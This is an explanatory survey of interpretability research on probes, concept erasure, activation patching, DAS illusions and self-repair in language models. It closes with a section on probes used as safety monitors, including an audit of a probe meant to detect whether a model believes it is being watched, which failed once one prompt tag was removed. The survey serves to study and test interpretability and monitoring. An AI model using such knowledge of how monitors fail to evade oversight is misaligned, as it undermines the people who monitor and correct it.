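This gives large weights to numbers that barely change, so the resulting direction may carry very little of the variation in the hidden states. In Mamba-130M, the probe's direction for parity carried on average no more variance than a random direction. Ablating it caused a drop of 0.02%, compared with 89% when Jiang erased many directions in the same model. Jiang therefore disregards a single-direction result if the direction carries less than three times the variance of a random one.

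The layer where a probe works best may also be a poor place to test a single direction, because a single direction may matter least there. On nesting depth, the probe for Mamba-130M peaked at the last layer with 99.0% accuracy, but ablating its direction there caused only a 0.7% drop in performance. A similar ablation four layers earlier caused a 46% drop. The probe for Pythia-160M also peaked at the last layer, where the drop was 19%, but the largest drop, 30%, came four layers earlier. These figures vary a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of about 20 points for the two largest drops. The last layer must contain the answer in both models, so the small drop in Mamba again suggests redundancy.

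### When the removal takes too much

When labels are correlated, it is hard to remove the signal for only one of them. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can rely on a correlated feature even when that doesn't improve its accuracy.

For example, suppose each state has two numbers, t for the model's task and c for the concept we want to remove. The sign of c always matches the concept label.

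| State (t, c) | Concept | Probe that uses c alone | Probe that uses (t + c)/√2 | State after ablating the mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | + | 3 | 1.41 | (−2, 2) |
| (−1, −1) | − | −1 | −1.41 | (0, 0) |
| (1, −3) | − | −3 | −1.41 | (2, −2) |

Both probes are always right, but many training methods favour a large margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example. The margin is 1 for the probe that uses c alone and 1.41 for the mixed probe, so these methods select the mixed probe. Logistic regression tends towards the same solution if it runs long enough on data that a linear boundary can separate.

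Suppose a model answers with the sign of t, never uses c, and makes no mistakes. Ablating the mixed probe's direction sets t to 0 for two of the four kinds of example, so the model has to guess on them. An experimenter who saw accuracy drop would wrongly conclude that the model used the concept. Ablating the mean difference instead would be safe if all four kinds were equally common, because t would then average 0 in both classes. If (1, 1) and (−1, −1) were more common than the others, the mean difference would also include t.

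Kumar and colleagues tested the same problem on trained classifiers. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" or "never". They trained it only on examples with the same value of the concept, so negation could not help it predict the labels, and then froze it. INLP should not have changed its answers. But whenever contradiction and negation were correlated in the data used for the removal, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. In the same kind of test, two tweet classifiers fell below 60% accuracy.

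Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and INLP was meant to remove information about sentence length. When the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, INLP had already mixed the features for number words and length by the time accuracy began to fall. Changing a sentence's length then shifted the classifier's output probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal, so INLP had made the classifier more dependent on length.

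Some damage is unavoidable when the labels are correlated. If the task label agrees with the concept in 80% of examples, anyone who can read the task label can guess the concept with 80% accuracy, so erasing the concept completely must also remove much of the information about the task label. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the eraser on balanced examples, in which the two labels are independent. Another check, recommended by Kumar and colleagues, is to apply the removal to a model known not to use the concept. If that model's answers change, a similar change in the model of interest is weak evidence that it uses the concept.

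Gentler erasers do less damage, but the same reasoning applies to them. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from BERT with mean projection, accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners but not at all on verbs or on adpositions such as "in". With INLP, it fell by 79 points on determiners, 10 on verbs and 22 on adpositions.

### Scoring completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) defines a score for each condition. *Completeness* measures how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and *selectivity* measures how little it changes other properties. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different quantity, the gap in probe accuracy between real and random labels.) Both scores come from *validation probes*, which the researchers train on unaltered states from separate data.

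Let P be the probabilities that a validation probe gives to the k possible values of the target after the intervention. If the aim is to remove the property, the probe should give every value the same probability, so

completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) · δ(P, uniform),

where δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the aim is to switch the property to another value, completeness is the probability that the probe gives to that value. For a property that should stay the same,

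selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before)/m,

where m is the largest distance possible from P_before. The overall score, *reliability*, is their harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

Suppose that after a removal, a validation probe still assigns a probability of 0.9 to a subject being singular. That is 0.4 from an even split, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the probability for another property moves from 0.8 to 0.7, selectivity is 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.33. Using the harmonic mean prevents an intervention that does nothing from getting a good score just because it is perfectly selective.

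Canby and colleagues applied this to BERT's choice of verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the number of the nearer noun ("keys") was supposed to stay the same. They compared six interventions, each at the strength that gave it the highest reliability. INLP and RLACE remove the target from the state. AlterRep uses the same directions as INLP but pushes the state to the opposite side of each boundary. The other three follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe until it predicts the other number. These are the scores at BERT's last layer:

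| Intervention | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear switch | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear switch | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep was the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12. In layers 1 to 9, all three nonlinear methods did better, which suggests that BERT represents number less linearly there. INLP and RLACE scored lowest at nearly every layer.

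INLP and RLACE could have low completeness even if little information remained. Canby and colleagues point out that the subject of every English sentence has grammatical number, so the validation probe has never learned from anything like an erased state. If the probe answered "singular" with certainty for every erased state, completeness would be 0, even though the answers would contain no information about the subject. Jiang's check avoids this problem by training a new probe, but that probe may learn to recover a remnant that the model's later layers, which are fixed, cannot use. The two checks have opposite weaknesses, so it is worth running both.

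The study was partly a reply to critics of causal probing, which tests whether a model uses a property by intervening on what a probe finds. Canby and colleagues argue that Kumar and colleagues and others had shown the failures only for linear removal, and only where the question was whether a model could be trained to use a property again. Their results support the first objection, since switching the property scored higher than removing it at every layer. The second is less convincing, because Kumar and colleagues kept their classifiers frozen in the main INLP experiments and still found damage.

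Canby and colleagues also found that more reliable interventions tended to change BERT's verb choices more. This is partly due to the type of intervention, since removing the signal perfectly leaves a model choosing between two verb forms at random, while switching it perfectly makes the model choose the wrong form every time.

### Later components that make up for the loss

An ablation can remove the signal and nothing else at one layer, yet do little damage because later layers compensate, an effect called *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes it in a language model with 7 billion parameters completing factual sentences. In one example, after the attention part of layer 18 was ablated, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more to the answer.

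To measure self-repair, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare two changes in the correct token's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities):

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the component's direct effect).

A component's direct effect is what the component itself adds to a logit. If it adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later changes have made up for the other 0.3.

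Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Removing all three lowered the margin between the logits of the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the three heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each alone did in total.

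Several mechanisms produce such effects. A model divides its last hidden state by a measure of that state's size before it computes the logits. Removing a component usually makes the state smaller, so the remaining components are divided by a smaller number and have a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. Another mechanism is that some components normally counteract earlier ones. If one component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, ablating the first removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In the task with Mary and John, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads that counteract the name movers.

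Rushing and Nanda found self-repair to be partial and very uneven, and doubted that one mechanism could explain it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one mechanism explains most of it. They propose that later components always oppose the earlier one, in proportion to its signal, and that an ablation releases this opposition rather than switching on a backup. They tested four language models that judged statements true or false, setting the main truth signal to several strengths between its value for the given statement and its value for a matching statement with the opposite truth value. The contributions of 68 of 81 later directions changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of them worked against the main signal. Backups that switched on only after a failure would have stayed flat and then jumped. Changes in normalisation explained at most 4.5%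 of the compensation they checked. The study covers a single task, but seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small also fit the pattern.

Their analysis also shows that zero ablation can push a signal far past its neutral value. Suppose a signal is 6 for a true statement and 4 for the matching false one, so the neutral value is 5. Switching the signal from 6 to 4 moves it 1 past neutral, while setting it to 0 moves it 5 past. Mean ablation comes closer to neutral, but Ahmad and colleagues note that it can still miss the neutral value for an individual pair.

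To limit self-repair, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation factor at its original value, or patching only a chosen path from the component to the output. Researchers can also hold later components at their original outputs, as Gong and colleagues did with the backups, to measure what the ablated component contributes when nothing compensates for it. They can ablate a direction at every layer, as in the refusal experiments, so that later layers cannot write it back.

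To find unknown backups, Gong and colleagues look for the heads whose ablation effect increases most when the main heads are also removed. This method identified the known backups in GPT-2 Small with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Holding normalisation fixed raised the AUROC to 0.983, so the backups were not an artefact of rescaling. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC was only 0.40. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, where compensation depended on what the ablated block computed and not just on the size of the disturbance.

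### Information that linear probes cannot find

Linear erasure can work as intended and still leave all the information about the label in the state. Suppose a state has two numbers, a and b, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is their product. Both classes have the average state (0, 0), so no linear probe can beat guessing. LEACE would leave the state unchanged, because neither number correlates with the label. But a later layer that multiplies the two numbers gets every label right. A removal test would show no drop in accuracy, although the model depends entirely on a and b.

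Such remnants do occur. For example, a nonlinear network recovered gender associations from word vectors after INLP. Canby and colleagues found that INLP and RLACE scored higher on completeness with linear validation probes than with nonlinear ones. Jiang compared linear and nonlinear probes on four combinations of task and architecture, and the nonlinear probes scored at most 0.75 percentage points higher. But Jiang compared them before any erasure, when the linear probes already scored over 99%, so the result is little evidence of what a nonlinear probe could recover afterwards.

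No general method yet stops every nonlinear classifier from recovering a removed concept. Jiang cites an eraser that blocked one kind of nonlinear classifier but not another. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) looks for a projection that makes the class distributions match, and reports that recovering the concept becomes steadily harder as the projection keeps fewer dimensions. But removing more dimensions also risks removing more unrelated information. Nonlinear information left behind matters least just before the output layer, where the remaining computation is almost linear, and most in early layers, where many nonlinear steps follow.

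### What a zero drop or a large drop allows us to conclude

The table assumes that the experimenter has compared the removal with equally many random directions and trained a new probe on the altered states.

| Drop in performance | New probe | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | succeeds | The model can do without these directions, but may use the label through others. |
| None | fails | The model probably does not need a linearly readable label at this layer. |
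| Large, but small for random directions | succeeds | The model depends on something in these directions. It may be the label or something correlated with it. |
| Large, but small for random directions | fails | The model may need the label, if the removal spared correlated information. |
| Large for random directions too | either | The test is uninformative at this number of directions. |

If removing the signal doesn't lower performance, the evidence that the model doesn't use it is strongest when a nonlinear probe also fails to recover the label, the size of the output stays the same, and performance still doesn't drop when later components are held at their original values. Even then, the finding applies only to the layer and inputs tested. The model may have used the label in an earlier layer and passed on only what it computed from it. The experimenter should also confirm that the same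 code lowers performance when it removes something the model is known to use.

A large drop supports the claim that the model uses the label if the eraser was fitted on balanced data, it does not change the answers of a model that does not use the label, and putting the label back repairs the damage. Even then, several signals may carry the label, as h1 and h2 do in the three-number model, so finding which one the model uses requires changing each separately.

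## Is the effect of an intervention the model's own?

An intervention can produce the expected answer by a route that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. Steering along h3 in the three-number model did this. Patching h3 avoided the problem because h3 is 0 in every ordinary run. But a patch along a direction that mixes several numbers can give h3 a value it had in neither run.

### A patch that works without the signal

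Take the direction v = (1, 0, 1)/√2. It combines h1 and h3 and leaves out h2, the only number the model uses. We patch along v from the average true statement, (3, 1, 0), into the average false one, (−3, −1, 0). The two states differ by (6, 2, 0), and the projection of this difference onto v is 6/√2. The patch therefore adds

(6/√2) · (1, 0, 1)/√2 = (3, 0, 3).

The patched state is (0, −1, 3), and the output rises from −1 to 2. Patching v, a direction that doesn't contain the signal the model uses, therefore moves the output by 3, while copying the whole state moves it by only 2. For pairs with opposite labels, patching v gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 91%, compared with 84% for patching h2 or the whole state. By the usual standard, v would look like the best explanation of how the model answers.

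The patch changes the output through h3, even though h3 is the same for both statements. The difference in h1, which doesn't itself affect the output, determines how far the patch moves the state along v, and half of the added amount goes into h3. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, in which a causally disconnected direction activates a dormant one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is especially vulnerable to this illusion because it searches for whatever direction changes the output.

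### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in GPT-2 Small, on the task from the self-repair experiments, where the model has to name Mary as the person John gives something to. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the name movers in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

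The researchers trained DAS to find the position signal in two places, inside this MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. At 100%, the two names' logits are equal on average, and above 100% the wrong name's logit is higher on average. The figures in brackets are the share of answers that switched to the wrong name.

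| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Whole state | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The MLP allows a clean test because its output matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lies in these dimensions, the direction lost most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so such a direction can exist regardless of what the layer has learned.

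The residual-stream direction passed the same test. Because no part of the residual stream is disconnected from all later heads, the researchers instead removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the three main name movers. The direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, which is independent evidence that the model reads it. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS on the residual stream. Every update to a token position goes through it, so the signal from earlier components cannot bypass the patch.

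They expect the illusion to be common, because any MLP between two components exchanging a signal should contain such a direction. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that made the model give another landmark's location, and again the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole MLP. The illusion may also explain why a method for editing facts in a model's weights can work at layers that don't appear to store the fact.

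### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue first that the test can reject a correct explanation. Their example is the small network that inspired the three-number model. It turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h2 + h3, so h3 carries the signal. Patching h3 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 5, as it should. After they removed the part of the h3 direction that the output ignores, the patch raised the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect.

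That figure depends on whether the remaining part, which has a length of only 0.45, is rescaled. Wu and colleagues used it at that length and wrote that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss larger. Rescaling actually removes the loss, and the patch gives 5 again. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as a patch along the line that the remaining part spans, which amounts to rescaling. But the illusory direction in this network also passes the rescaled test. When a network has a single output, that output depends on only one direction, so the remaining parts of all directions that affect the output lie on the same line. The example shows that the test is uninformative in such a small network, not that it rejects correct explanations.

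Their more general point doesn't depend on this calculation. Hidden states vary with the input along many directions that later layers don't use, and a direction fitted to real states will usually include some of that variation. So finding a disconnected part in a direction doesn't prove that the explanation is false. For instance, the mean difference in the three-number model is mostly h1, but it still contains the signal the model uses.

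Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from language models. Patching the MLP direction switched 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. In earlier work on another task, they had seen an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of around 85%. They add that measuring the effect as a percentage reduction can mislead. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead over the wrong name falls by about 50%, but the model's behaviour is the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer. The dispute matters less for this MLP because both groups conclude that it contributes little. Wu and colleagues' own search gave an IIA of 70%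 in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

The objection to the landmark experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Many directions may be able to make the model return the source's answer for a single pair. The experiment shows that illusory directions exist, but not that DAS would find one if it were trained on many facts and tested on others.

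The remaining question is partly one of interpretation. In the three-number model, the direction (1, 0, −1)/√2 moves the output by −3, the exact opposite of v's effect. One could say that the model contains two truth signals that cancel, and that the patch separates them. Wu and colleagues would regard confirmed cases in real models as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues accept that cancelling signals are possible but consider them unlikely, since nearly every MLP on the path would need such a pair. If using a signal means depending on it for ordinary inputs, the model uses neither, because together they contribute nothing to its answer until an experimenter changes one without the other.

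### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a more general account of such results. Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the output's sensitivity to each number in the state. To first order, patching along a unit vector d changes the output by

e(d) = (d · w)(d · Δ),

and patching the whole state changes it by w · Δ. For any complete set of perpendicular directions, the separate effects add up to the effect of the whole state. In the three-number model, w is (0, 1, 1), and the sum is exact because the output is linear.

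| Direction | Change to the state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 0, −1)/√2 | (3, 0, −3) | −3 |
| Whole state | (6, 2, 0) | 2 |

One direction can therefore have a larger effect than all the directions together only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. Here the other two directions together contribute −1. A larger effect is not evidence that a direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

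The formula also gives the largest effect a single direction can have, which is ½(w · Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖), or about 5.5 in the three-number model. The direction with this effect lies halfway between Δ and w. If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the largest effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last hidden state, on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, the best direction has 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

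Whether DAS finds such a direction depends on its loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability of the expected answer rises, even after the patch has reached the total effect of replacing the whole input. The researchers compared it with a squared error that is lowest when the patch has exactly the total effect, testing both at the last hidden state of 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations of model and task where some direction could. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. With the squared error, starting from the same initial directions, DAS typically ended within 3% of the total effect.

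Earlier layers showed the same tendency. In six smaller models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach. One site was the verb in the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Patching the verb's whole state produced 9% of the total effect, and patching the learned direction produced 86%. Holding all later attention patterns at their original values reduced the learned direction's effect to 9%. The direction had worked mainly by making later tokens attend more to the verb.

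Across all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with a patch of another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total.

On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching, while methods that choose a direction without running the intervention seldom score higher than whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that DAS's lead comes from its training objective. When they instead trained DAS with a squared-error loss to match the effect of whole-state patching at each site, most of the lead disappeared.

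They recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference. Attribute anything clearly above 1 to the training objective, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
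3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise holding attention fixed in every case, to see how much of the effect depends on it.

This check measures how large an effect should be, but it can't establish whether the direction is the right one. In the three-number model, patching along (0.93, 0, 0.36) moves the output by 2, the same as patching the whole state, although this direction also leaves out h2. Training DAS to match the reference could therefore return this direction. Conversely, patching along the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%), even though they had other good evidence that GPT-2 reads that direction.

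### States that the model never produces

The patched state (0, −1, 3) is also suspicious because no ordinary statement gives h3 a value of 3. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions routinely produce unnatural states. For example, suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. In language models, the researchers found that adding mean differences, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder and applying a version of DAS all shifted the distribution of states from that of natural states.

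Such a shift is harmless if it lies only in directions that later layers ignore. Patching h2 in the three-number model gives (−3, 1, 0), which is rare for either kind of statement, but the output changes through the number the model uses. Grant and colleagues call a shift *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs.

The researchers show with a small network that even adding a mean difference can change the answer through a unit that natural inputs never activate. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive, and each unit outputs 0 unless its input is positive. The third unit stays at 0 for all natural inputs. When the researchers added the mean difference between the classes to each of the two natural states in class B, the network assigned both to class A. One of the changed states activated the first unit, which also responds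 to a natural member of class A. The other activated only the third unit. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would have counted the two as equal successes.

A shift can also have effects that the experiment misses. In an extended version of this network, the same patch produces the expected answer in one context, but in another it produces an unrelated third class that the unpatched network would not choose there. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the states and trying it in several contexts.

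The shift matters to anyone who claims to have found the model's own mechanism, because the effect may come through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. It may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model. To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues added a term to the training loss that draws patched states towards natural states with the intended values. In a Llama-based model, a small weight on this term made the states more natural without lowering IIA. In synthetic tasks, training on a version of this term alone gave directions that transferred better to new classes. But they stress that making states more natural doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they had no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

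### Hidden pathways with a known answer

Testing such a method requires interventions that are known to work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created them by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u · x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the largest value of u · x on any test prompt, so the unit is silent on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes x further along u activates the unit, which then changes the scores of the possible answers. By switching the planted units off and repeating the intervention, the researchers could see whether its success depended on them.

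The experiments used two tasks: choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, and choosing "he" or "she" after a noun such as "king". In three of the four kinds of pathway, at least one unit takes a value outside its natural range. In the fourth, the planted units spread their influence over 128 existing neurons and keep each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

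The obvious detector measures how far the patched state lies from natural ones. The researchers also proposed a test further downstream. It reruns the intervention but limits each later MLP neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears:

contribution = max(0, drop in the preference) / typical natural preference.

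A variant first replaces the later activations with the closest combination of similar natural activations. The table shows how well each detector distinguished successes that depended on a planted pathway from other successes. The ranges are AUROCs across models, tasks and kinds of pathway.

| Detector | A unit leaves its range | All units stay in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to natural states (two measures) | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
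| Limiting each later neuron to its range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Matching natural combinations first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, both distance measures scored below 0.5 for every model, so successes through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than real successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes alter the answer, while real successes often need a larger change. A researcher who discarded the patches farthest from natural states would therefore have kept many that succeeded through a planted pathway.

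The downstream test works well when a single unit leaves its range, partly because it is designed to detect such units. The fourth kind of pathway is harder, and no detector handles it reliably. On these pathways, the variant did better on the Pythia models, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.85, but it scored 0.57 on pronouns in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen.

The benchmark also shows how readily DAS uses a shortcut. The researchers trained it on models that contained one of the first three kinds of pathway. On the pronoun task, the planted units produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On verb agreement, which GPT-2 represents strongly, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. A high IIA is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism when an easier route exists. The figures don't measure how often DAS goes wrong in practice, because the researchers made the shortcuts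 strong and aimed half of them at the expected kind of answer or at random. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural downstream activity reduced the share of pronoun-task successes that relied mostly on the planted units from nearly 100% to under 5%, while DAS still succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases.

### How often it happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the downstream test to the four models without planted pathways. They flagged a success if limiting the later neurons removed more than a typical natural preference. For whole-state patches, mean differences and ordinary DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen.

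They also tried to provoke the illusion by preventing DAS from using the direction it had already found and the direction of greatest variation in the hidden states. In Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search still succeeded 2,232 times, and the test flagged none of these successes. The simplest explanation is that the real signal spans more directions than the researchers excluded, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

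Qwen was the exception, and the test flagged 49 of restricted DAS's 154 successes on verb agreement and 10 of its 71 on pronouns. All the flagged cases came from patches at the last token, where whole-state patches produced no flagged cases. The neurons involved are active on ordinary inputs but were outside their usual range in these cases. Liu and Chen can only call the cases candidates, because Qwen has no planted pathways to switch off and later layers may also have reacted to the limits themselves.

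The low rates are reassuring only about failures in which a unit leaves its range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when a unit left its range, but less than 3% when all units stayed within theirs. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss effects that run through attention, which accounted for over half of the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found inside the network. That is one reason excess effects can be common while flagged successes are rare. Another is that an effect can be too large without pushing any single neuron out of its range.

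### When any network fits any algorithm

So far, each patch has followed a straight direction. Networks are nonlinear and may not store every concept along a line, so a researcher might want to allow curved paths too. The general procedure applies an invertible map to the hidden state, replaces one of the new coordinates with its value from the source run, and then applies the inverse map. Ordinary DAS restricts the map to a rotation.

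Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction this procedure can match any network to any algorithm for the task. They assume that

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- different inputs give different hidden states at every layer;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
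- the network solves the task.

Roughly, if the hidden state identifies the input, a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would output and select a hidden state that makes the network produce it. The experimenter then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

The experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues used the task with the two names and language models from the Pythia family. With a flexible nonlinear map, they reached an IIA of 100% on test sentences even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. IIA came close to 100% with a rotation only in a fully trained model. They also repeated an experiment from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), the paper that introduced DAS, in which a small network decides whether two pairs of inputs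 are either both equal or both unequal. The algorithm's intermediate results were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first when they used rotations, but this difference disappeared when they used nonlinear maps.

In practice, a flexible map can't fit everything. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the map or that it will work on new inputs. For one algorithm, which copies the first input before computing the answer, IIA stayed near 50% with every map. Simpler maps also became sufficient as the models trained, so comparing a trained network with a random one, using the same map, can still reveal something about what the network has learned. But Sutter and colleagues find no principled rule for how much flexibility to allow, and researchers never settled that question for probes either.

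The three-number model shows why the other checks cannot replace such a rule. Suppose the map keeps h1 and h3 unchanged and replaces h2 with h2 − s, where s is +1 if h1 is positive and −1 otherwise. This map is invertible, and it takes the average false statement, (−3, −1, 0), to (−3, 0, 0). Replacing the first coordinate with its value from the average true statement gives (3, 0, 0), and mapping back gives (3, 1, 0), the average true state. The patch is natural and has the same effect as copying the whole state, but the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model uses h1.

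Restricting the map to rotations rules out this case, but not the patch along (1, 0, 1)/√2. The restriction also assumes that the network stores concepts along straight directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are not stored this way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points to another assumption behind IIA, that different variables occupy separate parts of the hidden state. Researchers who claim that a model uses a signal therefore have to state how they think the model encodes it, and support that encoding with evidence other than the success of the patch.

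## Does a monitor need a signal that the model uses?

A monitor raises an alarm when a signal inside the model crosses a threshold. People can rely on the alarm without claiming anything about how the model computes its answers. On this view, a probe that separates dangerous from harmless cases on realistic data is a good monitor, even if the model does not use the signal.

The three-number model supports this position. The model uses h2 and ignores h1, yet h1 is the better detector of true statements, with an error rate of 2% compared with 16% for h2. Companies already use probes as alarms. Google has deployed them in Gemini to detect misuse, and in two variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a probe can pause the response while a second system checks the content.

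The opposing argument is that a thermometer works because the same physics connects mercury to heat in every room, whereas a probe's connection to a behaviour may hold only for the prompts used to fit it, or only until the next round of training. An AUROC measured beforehand cannot show that the connection has since broken. On this view, if the model uses the signal to produce the behaviour, the two should stay connected for as long as the model produces the behaviour that way.

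### A probe that depended on one tag

An independent audit in August 2026 tested a probe meant to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the auditor removed a single tag from the prompt. Removing a random stretch of text of the same length made little difference, and ablating the probe's direction did not remove the behaviour. The auditor concluded that the probe had tracked the prompt's text rather than the model's belief.

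The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the model could tell whether it was being observed only from the tag. Without the tag, even a perfect probe for the model's belief would fall to 0.50, since the model would have no reason to believe different things in the two conditions. A better test would convey the same fact in other words, or keep the tag and contradict it elsewhere in the prompt. Still, an operator could not rely on this probe for prompts without the tag.

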